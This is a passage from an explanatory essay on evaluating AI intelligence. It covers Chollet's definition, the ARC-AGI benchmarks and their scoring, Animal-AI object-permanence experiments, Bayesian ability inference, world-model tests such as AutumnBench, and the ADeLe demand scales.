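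Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience with Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed, so nobody can apply the formula directly to a real system. A test maker can still follow its logic by keeping priors and experience small and as equal as possible for every test-taker. Experience is easy to limit by giving only a few examples of each task. Priors are harder to limit because nobody can remove what people are born with.

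Chollet's solution is to build the test only on what people are born with. He relies on the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others put forward. It holds that infants are born with a few basic expectations, for instance that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things act with a goal, and that quantities and shapes can be compared. A puzzle that requires only these gives no advantage to someone who has read more books, and a developer can give the same expectations to a machine. Chollet acknowledges that this choice limits the test to measuring a human-like form of intelligence.

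### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

Chollet later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop to run contests on these puzzles. The foundation recounts their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest version. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models made little difference. Scores rose only when systems began to adapt to each puzzle during the test. Some trained briefly on the puzzle's examples, which brought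 entrants to 53.5% in 2024, and others reasoned at length before answering, as OpenAI's o3 did that December. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required more steps of reasoning per puzzle. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per task, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

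By then ARC Prize had evidence that leading models had learned the format. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the puzzles as bare arrays of integers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which number stands for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC puzzles do. ARC Prize suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on a dense sample of similar tasks. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times.

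The colour names are good evidence that ARC material was in the training data. They don't show that the model had seen the hidden test puzzles, or how much the familiarity raised its score. But the familiarity matters on Chollet's account, because it is experience, and the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores count only correct answers. A system could again score higher through more training data rather than more efficient learning. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde concludes that the old puzzles are still a hard test for anyone who limits the training data. Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using little beyond the ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

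### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small games, so the test-taker has to find the information that older versions provided in examples. ARC Prize links this change to Chollet's definition in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, arguing that an interactive test can track how efficiently a test-taker turns information from the environment into a working strategy.

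Each environment is a series of levels. At every turn the agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, or a short sequence of grids if something moves, and takes one action. It has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nothing changes while the agent thinks. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize tells models little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win.

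In the environment ls20, an agent has to discover several rules. The player must carry a symbol to a goal, but the symbol must first match the goal in shape and colour, and touching a moving marker rotates the symbol. Energy is limited, and stations that refill it work only once. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assumed it could reuse the stations and planned 43 moves on that assumption. The first move contradicted it, because the station the agent had just left disappeared, but this version of the agent didn't check its predictions while carrying out the plan. It made the other 42 moves, returned to the spent station, and ran out of energy.

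ARC Prize set up an in-house game studio to make the environments. The designers could use only core knowledge, which here means objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They had to avoid letters, numerals, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". The first level is deliberately easy and teaches the controls. Later levels get harder by combining what the player learned earlier rather than by adding ever more obscure rules.

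ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 environments as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The private environments are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the older puzzles. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves, to discourage anyone from reporting results on that set.

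An environment also had to be new. ARC Prize discarded ideas that resembled existing video games and compared its own environments with one another by program length, much as the compression tests do. Two environments are too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions put end to end. This rule is lenient because, when the separate solutions are equally long, it catches only near-duplicates, which one program no longer than either solution can solve.

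The studio then checked that luck wouldn't be enough to win. Programs that pressed random buttons were not supposed to finish any level within 50,000 steps, or any level after the first within a million steps. Another program mapped the states a player can reach and the actions that connect them, then used the map to calculate or bound the chance of winning at random. ARC Prize's limit was 1 in 10,000, but it allows a higher chance on the first level. In ls20, for example, the chance of finishing the first level at random is 1 in 355.

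About ten members of the public tried each environment at a test centre in San Francisco. They played it once, without instructions, for up to 30 minutes. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every environment they finished. An environment qualified if at least two people independently completed all its levels. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

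### Relative human action efficiency

The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize sets that baseline at the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

If h is the baseline and a is the agent's number of actions, the score for a completed level is:

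S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Because the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize wanted to give little credit to systems that try everything until something works. It also stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the score, because finishing at that point would earn only 4%.

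Each level's weight equals its number. Later levels count more because they require an understanding of the game, while luck can help on the early ones. The score for an environment is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The final score is the average over all environments.

An environment might have five levels whose weights add up to 15. An agent matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, needs twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2, and then fails level 4.

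| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | same as baseline | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | twice the baseline | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | same as baseline | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The result is (1 + 0.5 + 3) / 15, or 30%. The agent completed levels with a combined weight of 6, so the most it could have got is 6/15, or 40%. (Five levels keep the arithmetic short, and ARC Prize uses the same number in its own examples. The public environments have between six and ten.)

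The ARC-AGI-3 paper is inconsistent about the maximum level score. Its text gives a range of 0% to 115%, but its formula limits h/a to 1.15 and then squares the result, which would allow 1.15², or about 132%. The text is correct. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum at 1.15, and the papers *Workspace Optimization* (2026) and *OPINE-World* (2026) both describe the official scoring software as squaring the ratio before applying the limit. An agent therefore reaches the maximum once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, whereas applying the limit before squaring would require 13% fewer.

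The bonus on one level can also make up for a shortfall on another, so an AI can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize states in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In a five-level environment, an agent that scores 1.15 on the first four levels needs only 0.7 on the last to average 1, and it can get 0.7 while taking about 20% more actions than the baseline. It can't make up for a level that it failed to complete.

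ARC Prize introduced the bonus deliberately. Until 14 April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize found that one unlucky early choice could prevent a player from matching this baseline, and that a player who easily beat it on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. It changed the baseline to the median and raised the limit, and it estimates that scores rose by about half a percentage point.

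A count of actions is only a rough substitute for Chollet's denominator, because it covers what the agent experiences inside the environment but not what it learned before. Two models that play identically get the same score, even if one trained on a million similar games and the other has never seen one. The older puzzles had the same weakness, and ARC Prize relies on secrecy and novelty to limit it. The count also excludes thinking. A person who presses a button to see what happens may learn the same thing as a model that spends an hour working out the likely effect, but only the person uses an action.

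### Scores since March 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the private environments for commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 got 0.1%. Within six months the top score had passed 60%. Zeng and colleagues list the results together with the date at which each model's training data ends:

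| Model | Release (2026) | Training data ends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | August 2025 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | January 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | February 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | May 2026 | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | August | February 2026 | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | April 2026 | 62.7% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led in ARC Prize's standard set-up with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With software that preserves a model's own reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%.

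Both models above 30% in the table have training data from after the benchmark's release, and none of the others reached 8%, so exposure to the format may have contributed to the jump. As far as ARC Prize knows, the private environments were not in anyone's training data, but descriptions of the format and imitations of the public games could have been. Exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because newer models are better at most things. Most of the weaker models could also have seen the format, since three of the games had been public since a preview in July 2025, before those models' training data ends. There is also some evidence that older models had more ability than their scores suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports such a rise for GPT-5.6 without any new training.

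ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, in the more favourable set-up, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. It now describes success as nearly binary for leading models, because once a model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. Brute-force methods still waste actions, but for the leading models the efficiency score may add less to a plain count of completed levels than its designers had hoped.

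Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per environment if it covered all 55, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's paper treats efficiency in computation, time and energy as separate factors that a test could also consider. ARC Prize publishes the cost next to the score.

ARC Prize 2026, the organisation's yearly competition, tests open-source systems that run without internet access on limited hardware. Entrants may prepare for the benchmark as much as they like. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won the final contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24% a year earlier, and four teams passed the target of 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the same winning score. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.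 In the 2025 preview contest, which used only three hidden environments, the best entry scored 12.58% with a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

One entrant, Frieder (2026), describes such a system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. It uses an open-source language model that doesn't train on the test games. The system tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to consult later in the game. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

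In Chollet's terms, many of those choices are priors that a person supplied. ARC Prize therefore keeps competition entries separate from its official leaderboard, which is for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared. It says the leaderboard isn't meant to measure the human intelligence that goes into building a system for one test. This distinction is clear in principle but hard for outsiders to apply, because they can't check what a company trained its model on.

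### A human yardstick

ARC-AGI-3 uses people as its baseline, takes its priors from human infants, and includes only environments that people can solve. *momom2's shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, calls the headline comparison at the launch, with humans at 100% and AI below 1%, "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a method that was bound to produce that result. The post objects that the metric guarantees high human scores, penalizes performance below human level and hides performance above it.

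ARC Prize's published data support the first of these complaints. On the 25 public environments, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 players finished the environment bp35, while all ten players of r11l finished it. The private environments are harder. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

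The human score of 100% is also true by definition, because the baseline comes only from people who completed the level. For five public environments, ARC Prize lists how far each of the ten players got. A player's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels they completed, so the average score of those players was at most about 67%, and at most 44% on one of the five, ka59. ARC Prize's scoring rules fairly describe the baseline as "typical proficient human performance". A model that scores 70% may already do better than the average person who came to the test centre, but this is uncertain without human scores for the private environments.

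No reasonable change to the formula would have closed the gap between people and models at launch. People with no preparation finished more than 40% of their attempts at the public games, while the best models completed almost nothing on the private ones. The choice of formula matters much more now that models score between 50% and 100%.

The third complaint, about superhuman performance, has also become more serious as scores have risen. *Tycho* (2026) reports that two models reached 100% on the public environments with its software. Claude Opus 5 needed fewer actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed 7,766, but the official score treats them as equal. *Tycho* also ranks each run among the recorded human runs, which separates the models slightly more but still can't measure improvement beyond the best human. *Witness* (2026), which applies the same formula to other puzzles, reports a second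 version of the score that replaces the human baseline with the optimal solution. This version can measure improvement until play is perfect, but it penalizes learners, because a player who starts without the rules has to use some actions to find them.

Even with a different baseline, the tasks would still favor human ways of learning, because human testers screen them. A machine might learn very quickly in environments that people find hopeless, such as ones with twelve dimensions or rules that depend on events thousands of steps earlier, but any such environment would fail the screening. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a system is bad at learning what people learn easily, but not how well it learns anything else.

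ARC Prize answers that it set out to compare machines with people. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and describes people as the only proof that general intelligence is possible. Its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between machines and people, and once a gap has closed, ARC Prize looks for another. Comparison with people is right for that purpose, so the answer meets most of the objection. It also means that RHAE measures how far a system is from human learning in one kind of environment, not learning efficiency in general.

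Always looking for the next gap could turn the test into a kind of CAPTCHA, a risk that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo saw in a constantly renewed IQ battery. ARC Prize reduces this risk by deciding in advance what each version will test, such as exploration and goal-setting in ARC-AGI-3, instead of just collecting tasks that models fail. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will require a system to create new ideas. ARC Prize cautions that Astra's result doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed, deterministic rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people have to learn.

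A single number also can't show why an agent failed. ARC Prize intends the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, but an agent that never noticed a clue may take as many actions as one that noticed it and planned badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, largely determines the scores. ARC Prize disagrees. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a hand-made strategy, and ARC Prize concludes from this that the model could read the grids. But on another game the same model scored 0% with and without that help, and the score alone doesn't reveal which ability was missing.

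## Controlled virtual environments that isolate one ability

Psychologists who study animals also have to work out which ability a subject lacks when it fails a test. They can't explain the rules of a test to a chick or ask it why it went left, so they run several versions of the test that differ in one detail and compare the chick's behaviour.

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, argues that general-purpose AI systems need ability-oriented evaluation. Some researchers have rebuilt animal experiments in software for this purpose. Others let a system explore a small simulated world, then change that world to test whether the system understood how the world worked.

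### An animal laboratory in software

Animal-AI, first released in 2019, is a simulated three-dimensional arena with realistic physics. The agent sees the arena in first person, as in a video game. It gains points by touching green and yellow balls, which stand for food, and loses points in red zones, which stand for punishments such as electric shocks. It also loses points over time. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts researchers use to build tests, including walls, ramps, tunnels, buttons and movable blocks.

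The arena was first used for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which had 300 tests in three variants each. The tests formed ten levels, from fetching food in plain sight to using tools. Entrants could train their agents in the arena with its standard objects, but the organisers kept the tests secret, so the agents faced new problems made mostly of familiar objects.

### A hidden ball and its controls

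Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara tested it in day-old chicks. The review *Thinking chickens* reports that chicks go to the correct screen when the hidden object is a red ball that they have imprinted on and treat as a companion.

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used an Animal-AI version of this experiment. Its most demanding form works as follows:

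1. The software freezes the agent in place while a ball starts to roll away from the centre of the arena.
2. The lights go out while the ball is still equally far from both sides, and the ball rolls to one side in the dark.
3. The lights come back on and the ball is out of sight. Only one wall could be hiding it, and the agent is now free to move.

An agent that goes behind that wall may have object permanence, or it may have succeeded for another reason. An agent that doesn't may simply be bad at steering. The researchers therefore added other tasks and other agents to check these alternatives.

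| Alternative explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent can't steer, climb ramps or avoid red zones | Simple navigation tasks |
| The layout is too difficult | The same layout with the ball in view |
| The agent goes to where it last saw the ball | The blackout, since it last saw the ball in the middle |
| The agent goes behind the largest wall | A test with three equal walls, and one with holes instead of walls |
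| The agent was lucky | Agents that move at random |
| The agent searches without remembering the ball | An agent with fixed rules and no memory |

In one test, the ball drops behind one of three walls, and the agent has to pick a ramp and can't come back. In the other, the ball falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. An agent could pass both by going to where the ball disappeared, so neither test is enough without the rolling ball.

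Thirty children aged 4 to 7 played 51 of these tasks, and the software agents played all 4,202. Ten of the agents had learned by trial and error, five with an algorithm called PPO and five with Dreamer-v3, which also learns to predict what will happen next. The table shows the pass rates, in per cent, of the Dreamer agent with the best overall result. That agent had trained on the navigation tasks and on the versions with a visible ball.

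| Test | Random agents | Fixed rules, no memory | Dreamer-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three walls, ball visible | 12.5 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| Three walls, ball hidden | 6.7 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Holes, ball visible | 8.7 | 58.0 | 70.4 |
| Holes, ball hidden | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Rolling ball, visible | 7.2 | 68.4 | 40.6 |
| Rolling ball, hidden | 3.1 | over 48 | 21.4 |

Given the controls, the last row is not good evidence of object permanence. Dreamer found the hidden ball seven times as often as the random agents, but the agent with no memory found it more than twice as often as Dreamer. That agent walks around any wall in its way and heads for the ball once it sees it, which is evidently enough to pass almost half of these tests. Dreamer's failure with the three walls is no evidence either way, since it also failed when the ball was visible. The clearest evidence comes from the tests with holes. Dreamer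 passed 70% of them when it could see the ball and 6% when it couldn't, so it probably failed because the ball was hidden.

The children passed 74% of their tasks, and Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. Pass rates rose from 68% among four-year-olds to 86% among seven-year-olds, although only three seven-year-olds took part.

### Children, trained agents and language models

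*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) is the widest comparison with children. It compares 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition on 40 tests, four from each level. The children got 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the levels that involved fetching visible food and choosing between visible rewards, and the children did better on the other eight. At least six children solved each test.

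Pairs of similar tests are more informative than these averages. Two of the tests reward an agent for waiting until a larger amount of food arrives. The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, each did well on one and badly on the other. The main difference between the tests was that the lights went out at intervals in one, which suggests that neither agent had a general ability to wait. In another pair, the agents' scores on a simple navigation task changed significantly when the walls, floor and ceiling had different colours.

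The children and the agents weren't tested under equal conditions. The children had twice as much time and could learn from one level to the next. The agents received their own speed as a number, while the children had to read it off the screen. The children also played at home, where nobody could check whether a parent helped. Their scores fell into two loose groups that were related to experience with joystick games but not to age, so the tests were partly measuring skill at video games.

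In later runs, Voudouris and colleagues trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 on one variant of each of the 300 tests and then tested them on all three variants. Dreamer would have come 25th in a field of 64, only two places above an agent with a few handwritten rules, even though it had trained on some of the test variants. PPO would have come 61st, one place below an agent that moves at random. More training or a better order of training tasks might have helped.

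*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) gave the same 40 tests to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each turn, the model received a picture of the arena and answered with commands such as "Go" and "Turn" followed by a number. Unlike a chick, it also received a written explanation of the rules, the objects and how to move. The models passed some tests on the first two levels and very few after that. The children did better on every level. Adding a worked example with pictures on the first three levels made no consistent difference to the models' results.

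This result is weak evidence about the models' understanding of physical objects. A model saw only one picture after each set of commands, so it could turn 180 degrees and miss a ball it had swung past. Models often lined up almost correctly with a ball, walked past it and had to turn around, and each attempt ended after 30 sets of commands. Children could correct their course at every moment. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the agent may have been harder than the reasoning in some tests. All three models are also from 2024 and far behind those of late 2026.

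### Inferring abilities from passes and failures

Comparing tests with their controls by hand becomes impractical when the tasks differ in a dozen ways. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) automates the reasoning. Suppose an agent fails to find a hidden ball, a task that requires navigation, memory and object permanence. If it passes other tasks with difficult navigation, and others that rely heavily on memory, its weakness is probably object permanence.

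Their method uses a measurement layout, a network of equations that connects the features of a task and the abilities of an agent to the agent's chance of success. For fetching a visible ball, the main equation is roughly:

chance of success = σ(navigation ability − distance of the ball) × σ(visual ability − smallness of the ball)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference between ability and demand into a probability, which is 0.5 when the two are equal. If an agent's navigation ability exceeds the demand by 2, the navigation factor is 0.88. If its visual ability also falls short by 1, the visual factor is 0.27, and its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.27, or about 0.24. The layout multiplies the factors because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the ball. The full version adds a penalty if the ball starts behind the agent, a possible preference for turning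 left or right, and a noise term for behaviour the other terms don't explain.

Burden and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to estimate an agent's level of each ability from its record of passes and failures, starting from the assumption that all levels are equally likely. They did this for 68 competition entrants on 69 simple tasks, measuring navigation on a scale up to 5.3 and vision on a scale up to 1.9. One agent passed 36% of the tasks and scored 0.25 for navigation and 1.07 for vision. Another passed 39% and scored 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision. Despite their similar success rates, the first agent could apparently see the ball but not reach it, while the second had the opposite problem. The estimates are rough; the first agent's vision score has a standard deviation of 0.51.

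This approach needs only one agent's results, so evaluators don't have to choose a representative population of machines. The inferred abilities also help predict performance. When the researchers held back a fifth of the tasks, the layout predicted the results better than the overall success rate did for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks.

For a stricter check, the researchers split into two teams. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks, most of them control tasks. The other team saw only the results and had to work out each agent's abilities. It described about 75% of the agents correctly and did especially well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness.

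The method did not detect the "fraudsters", agents that imitate object permanence with a trick such as going to where they last saw the ball. This is probably because only 36 of the 586 tasks with a hidden ball were rolling-ball tasks, where this trick fails. The layout also did not represent such tricks. Another agent had object permanence only in the test with three walls, but the layout didn't record the type of test, so the team wrongly concluded that the agent had none. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error for object permanence was 0.28 across all the agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents that the first team had built only from features in the layout. The method is therefore good at choosing among explanations its users have thought of, but unreliable when the true explanation is missing.

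### Good predictions from a wrong model

Object permanence is one piece of knowledge about how the world works. A broader test would check whether a system has a correct world model, an internal picture of an environment that it can use to answer many different questions. Accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a system has one.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn. The researchers then checked whether a network accepted the same onward routes after two different routes to the same junction, as it should if it has a correct map, and often it didn't. A map reconstructed from one network's directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to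 pass over others. When the researchers forced the networks to take detours, many of the routes failed.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Their network predicted orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best fitted those answers changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The results show that a test of ordinary predictions can miss this kind of error, and that changing the situation can expose it. They don't show that large language models have wrong world models, because these networks were small and trained on narrow data.

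### WorldTest and AutumnBench

WorldTest, from Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, turns this idea into a general procedure:

1. The examiner tells the agent what type of question will follow and how the scoring works, but none of the details.
2. The agent explores an environment without any reward. It can reset the environment as often as it likes, and it decides when it is ready for the test.
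3. The examiner picks a specific question and creates a new version of the environment in which answering it is the goal.
4. The agent acts in the new version, using what it learned in the original.
5. The examiner scores only these actions, so it doesn't matter whether the agent stores its knowledge as a program, as a neural network or in a human brain.

Warrier and colleagues write the third step as a function, τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H). It takes the original environment M and the specific question ξ, and returns the new environment M′, the scoring rule R and the number of steps H. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, scores an agent while it is still working out the game.

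AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and strategy games such as Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three types of question, which makes 129 tasks. Warrier and colleagues explain the types by comparing them to knowing one's own kitchen:

- **Prediction** is like knowing how long the food in a covered pot still needs. The agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture covered and picks the missing content of the last frame from six options.
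- **Change detection** is like noticing that someone has moved the knives to another drawer. One rule changes during the test, and the agent has to report when. It gets part of the credit for a late answer and none for one that is too early.
- **Planning** is like cooking a set of recipes. The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and it can no longer reset.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 environments and on all three types of question. Human scores were close to the maximum, while the models often failed. When the researchers ranked the models by computing cost per problem, scores rose steadily with cost in only 25 of the 43 environments.

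The human score, however, is the 80th percentile of 20 people's results on each task, which the researchers chose because many online participants make little effort. On a pass-or-fail task, this gives humans full marks if five of the 20 succeed. Comparing this fairly good human result with a model's single attempt exaggerates a typical person's lead. The models also read the grids as lists of colour names, while people saw pictures. The lead may have shrunk since then, given how quickly models improved on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026.

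Differences in how people and models explored may help explain why people scored better. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up 12.5% of the distinct actions that people tried, while for every model the two together came to less than 7%. Claude never used the reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to see whether one change makes a difference. This suggests that people used resets to test their guesses, but it doesn't prove that resetting caused their better scores. One way to find out would be to remove the reset for some participants.

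In the prediction tasks, some models also kept applying a rule they had inferred earlier, even after noticing that the test contradicted it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes testing belief revision directly by changing one piece of evidence while keeping the amount of computation fixed. A system that revises its beliefs properly should change only the part of its plan that the new evidence contradicts. A system that just keeps guessing may eventually find the right answer, but its changes won't match the evidence.

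### From the arena to the world

Animal-AI takes its tests from experiments that psychologists have already validated on people and animals, which Mecattaf and colleagues see as a strength, but that validity doesn't automatically carry over to the software. In two of the tests on the hardest level, the agent must use a block as a hook to drag food out of a red zone. Children between 6 and 10 did poorly on them, although Voudouris and colleagues point out that infants can solve physical versions at about 42 weeks. The children surely understood hooks, but the game has no action for pulling, and the hook is too large for the player to see all of it at once. A machine that fails these tests may understand hooks just as well as the children did.

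Conversely, a pass may mean less than it seems to, because the environments are so simple. No AutumnBench world has more than five types of object, and most are grids of 16 × 16 cells. A system could know every rule of such a world and still understand little about a place as complex as a kitchen. Warrier and colleagues suggest using the same procedure with robots and in environments with richer physics or several agents, but mistakes in perception and control would again be harder to separate from mistakes in understanding.

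Researchers still choose which abilities to test. Animal-AI was built mainly to test spatial and physical reasoning. WorldTest doesn't require a list of abilities, but someone has to write the rules of each world and decide what to ask about it. Software can already produce thousands of variations on an Animal-AI test by changing colours, sizes and positions, which makes the test harder to pass by memorising. Inventing a test for an ability nobody had in mind takes a different kind of automatic search.

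## Rating what each task demands

Burden and colleagues could work out an agent's abilities from its passes and failures because the software records how far away a ball is and how small it looks. Exam questions in law or chemistry don't come with such measurements. To apply the same reasoning to them, someone first has to rate how much logic, knowledge or reading each question requires, on scales that fit both subjects.

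*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed such scales, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), gives each question a demand level on every scale, based on how much of that ability the question requires. It then places AI systems on the same scales. A system's scores form an ability profile, which should describe the system independently of any single benchmark. ADeLe comes out of universal psychometrics, co-author Hernández-Orallo's programme for measuring people, animals and machines within one framework.

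### Eighteen scales with an open top

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences, everyday knowledge |
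| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality, volume |

The cognitive abilities come from an older list of 14 that drew on human psychology, research on animals, and AI. Zhou and colleagues dropped those that don't apply to text, such as hearing, and split some of the rest.

Each scale has a rubric that describes the ability and defines six levels, from 0 (not required) to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. Because the top level is open-ended, a later version can subdivide it without changing the levels below. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

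Zhou and colleagues use a rule of thumb to make levels comparable across scales. A question's level is the lowest number l for which at least 95% of groups of 10^l people would include someone who answers it correctly. (The preprint says the highest number, but larger groups always do at least as well, so it must mean the lowest.) Level 3 therefore covers questions that between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer.

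Nobody tested such groups, and one of the paper's examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally-Anne task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 on the scale for modelling other minds. Under the rule, at most about 3 people in 1,000 could solve it, yet most children can by the age of five. Comparisons between scales are therefore less secure than comparisons within one scale.

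### Difficulty without ability

A question can be harder or easier for reasons that have little to do with any ability. Zhou and colleagues call these dimensions extraneous and track three of them:

- **Atypicality** is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. A system may answer a common question from memory, which makes it look more capable than it is.
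- **Volume** is the logarithm of the time that a fully competent person would need. Suppose a question consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are. A system that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all ten right only 60% of the time, although the question requires no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition.
- **Unguessability** is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. It is a property of the format rather than a demand, so it has its own scale from 0 to 100 and doesn't count among the 18.

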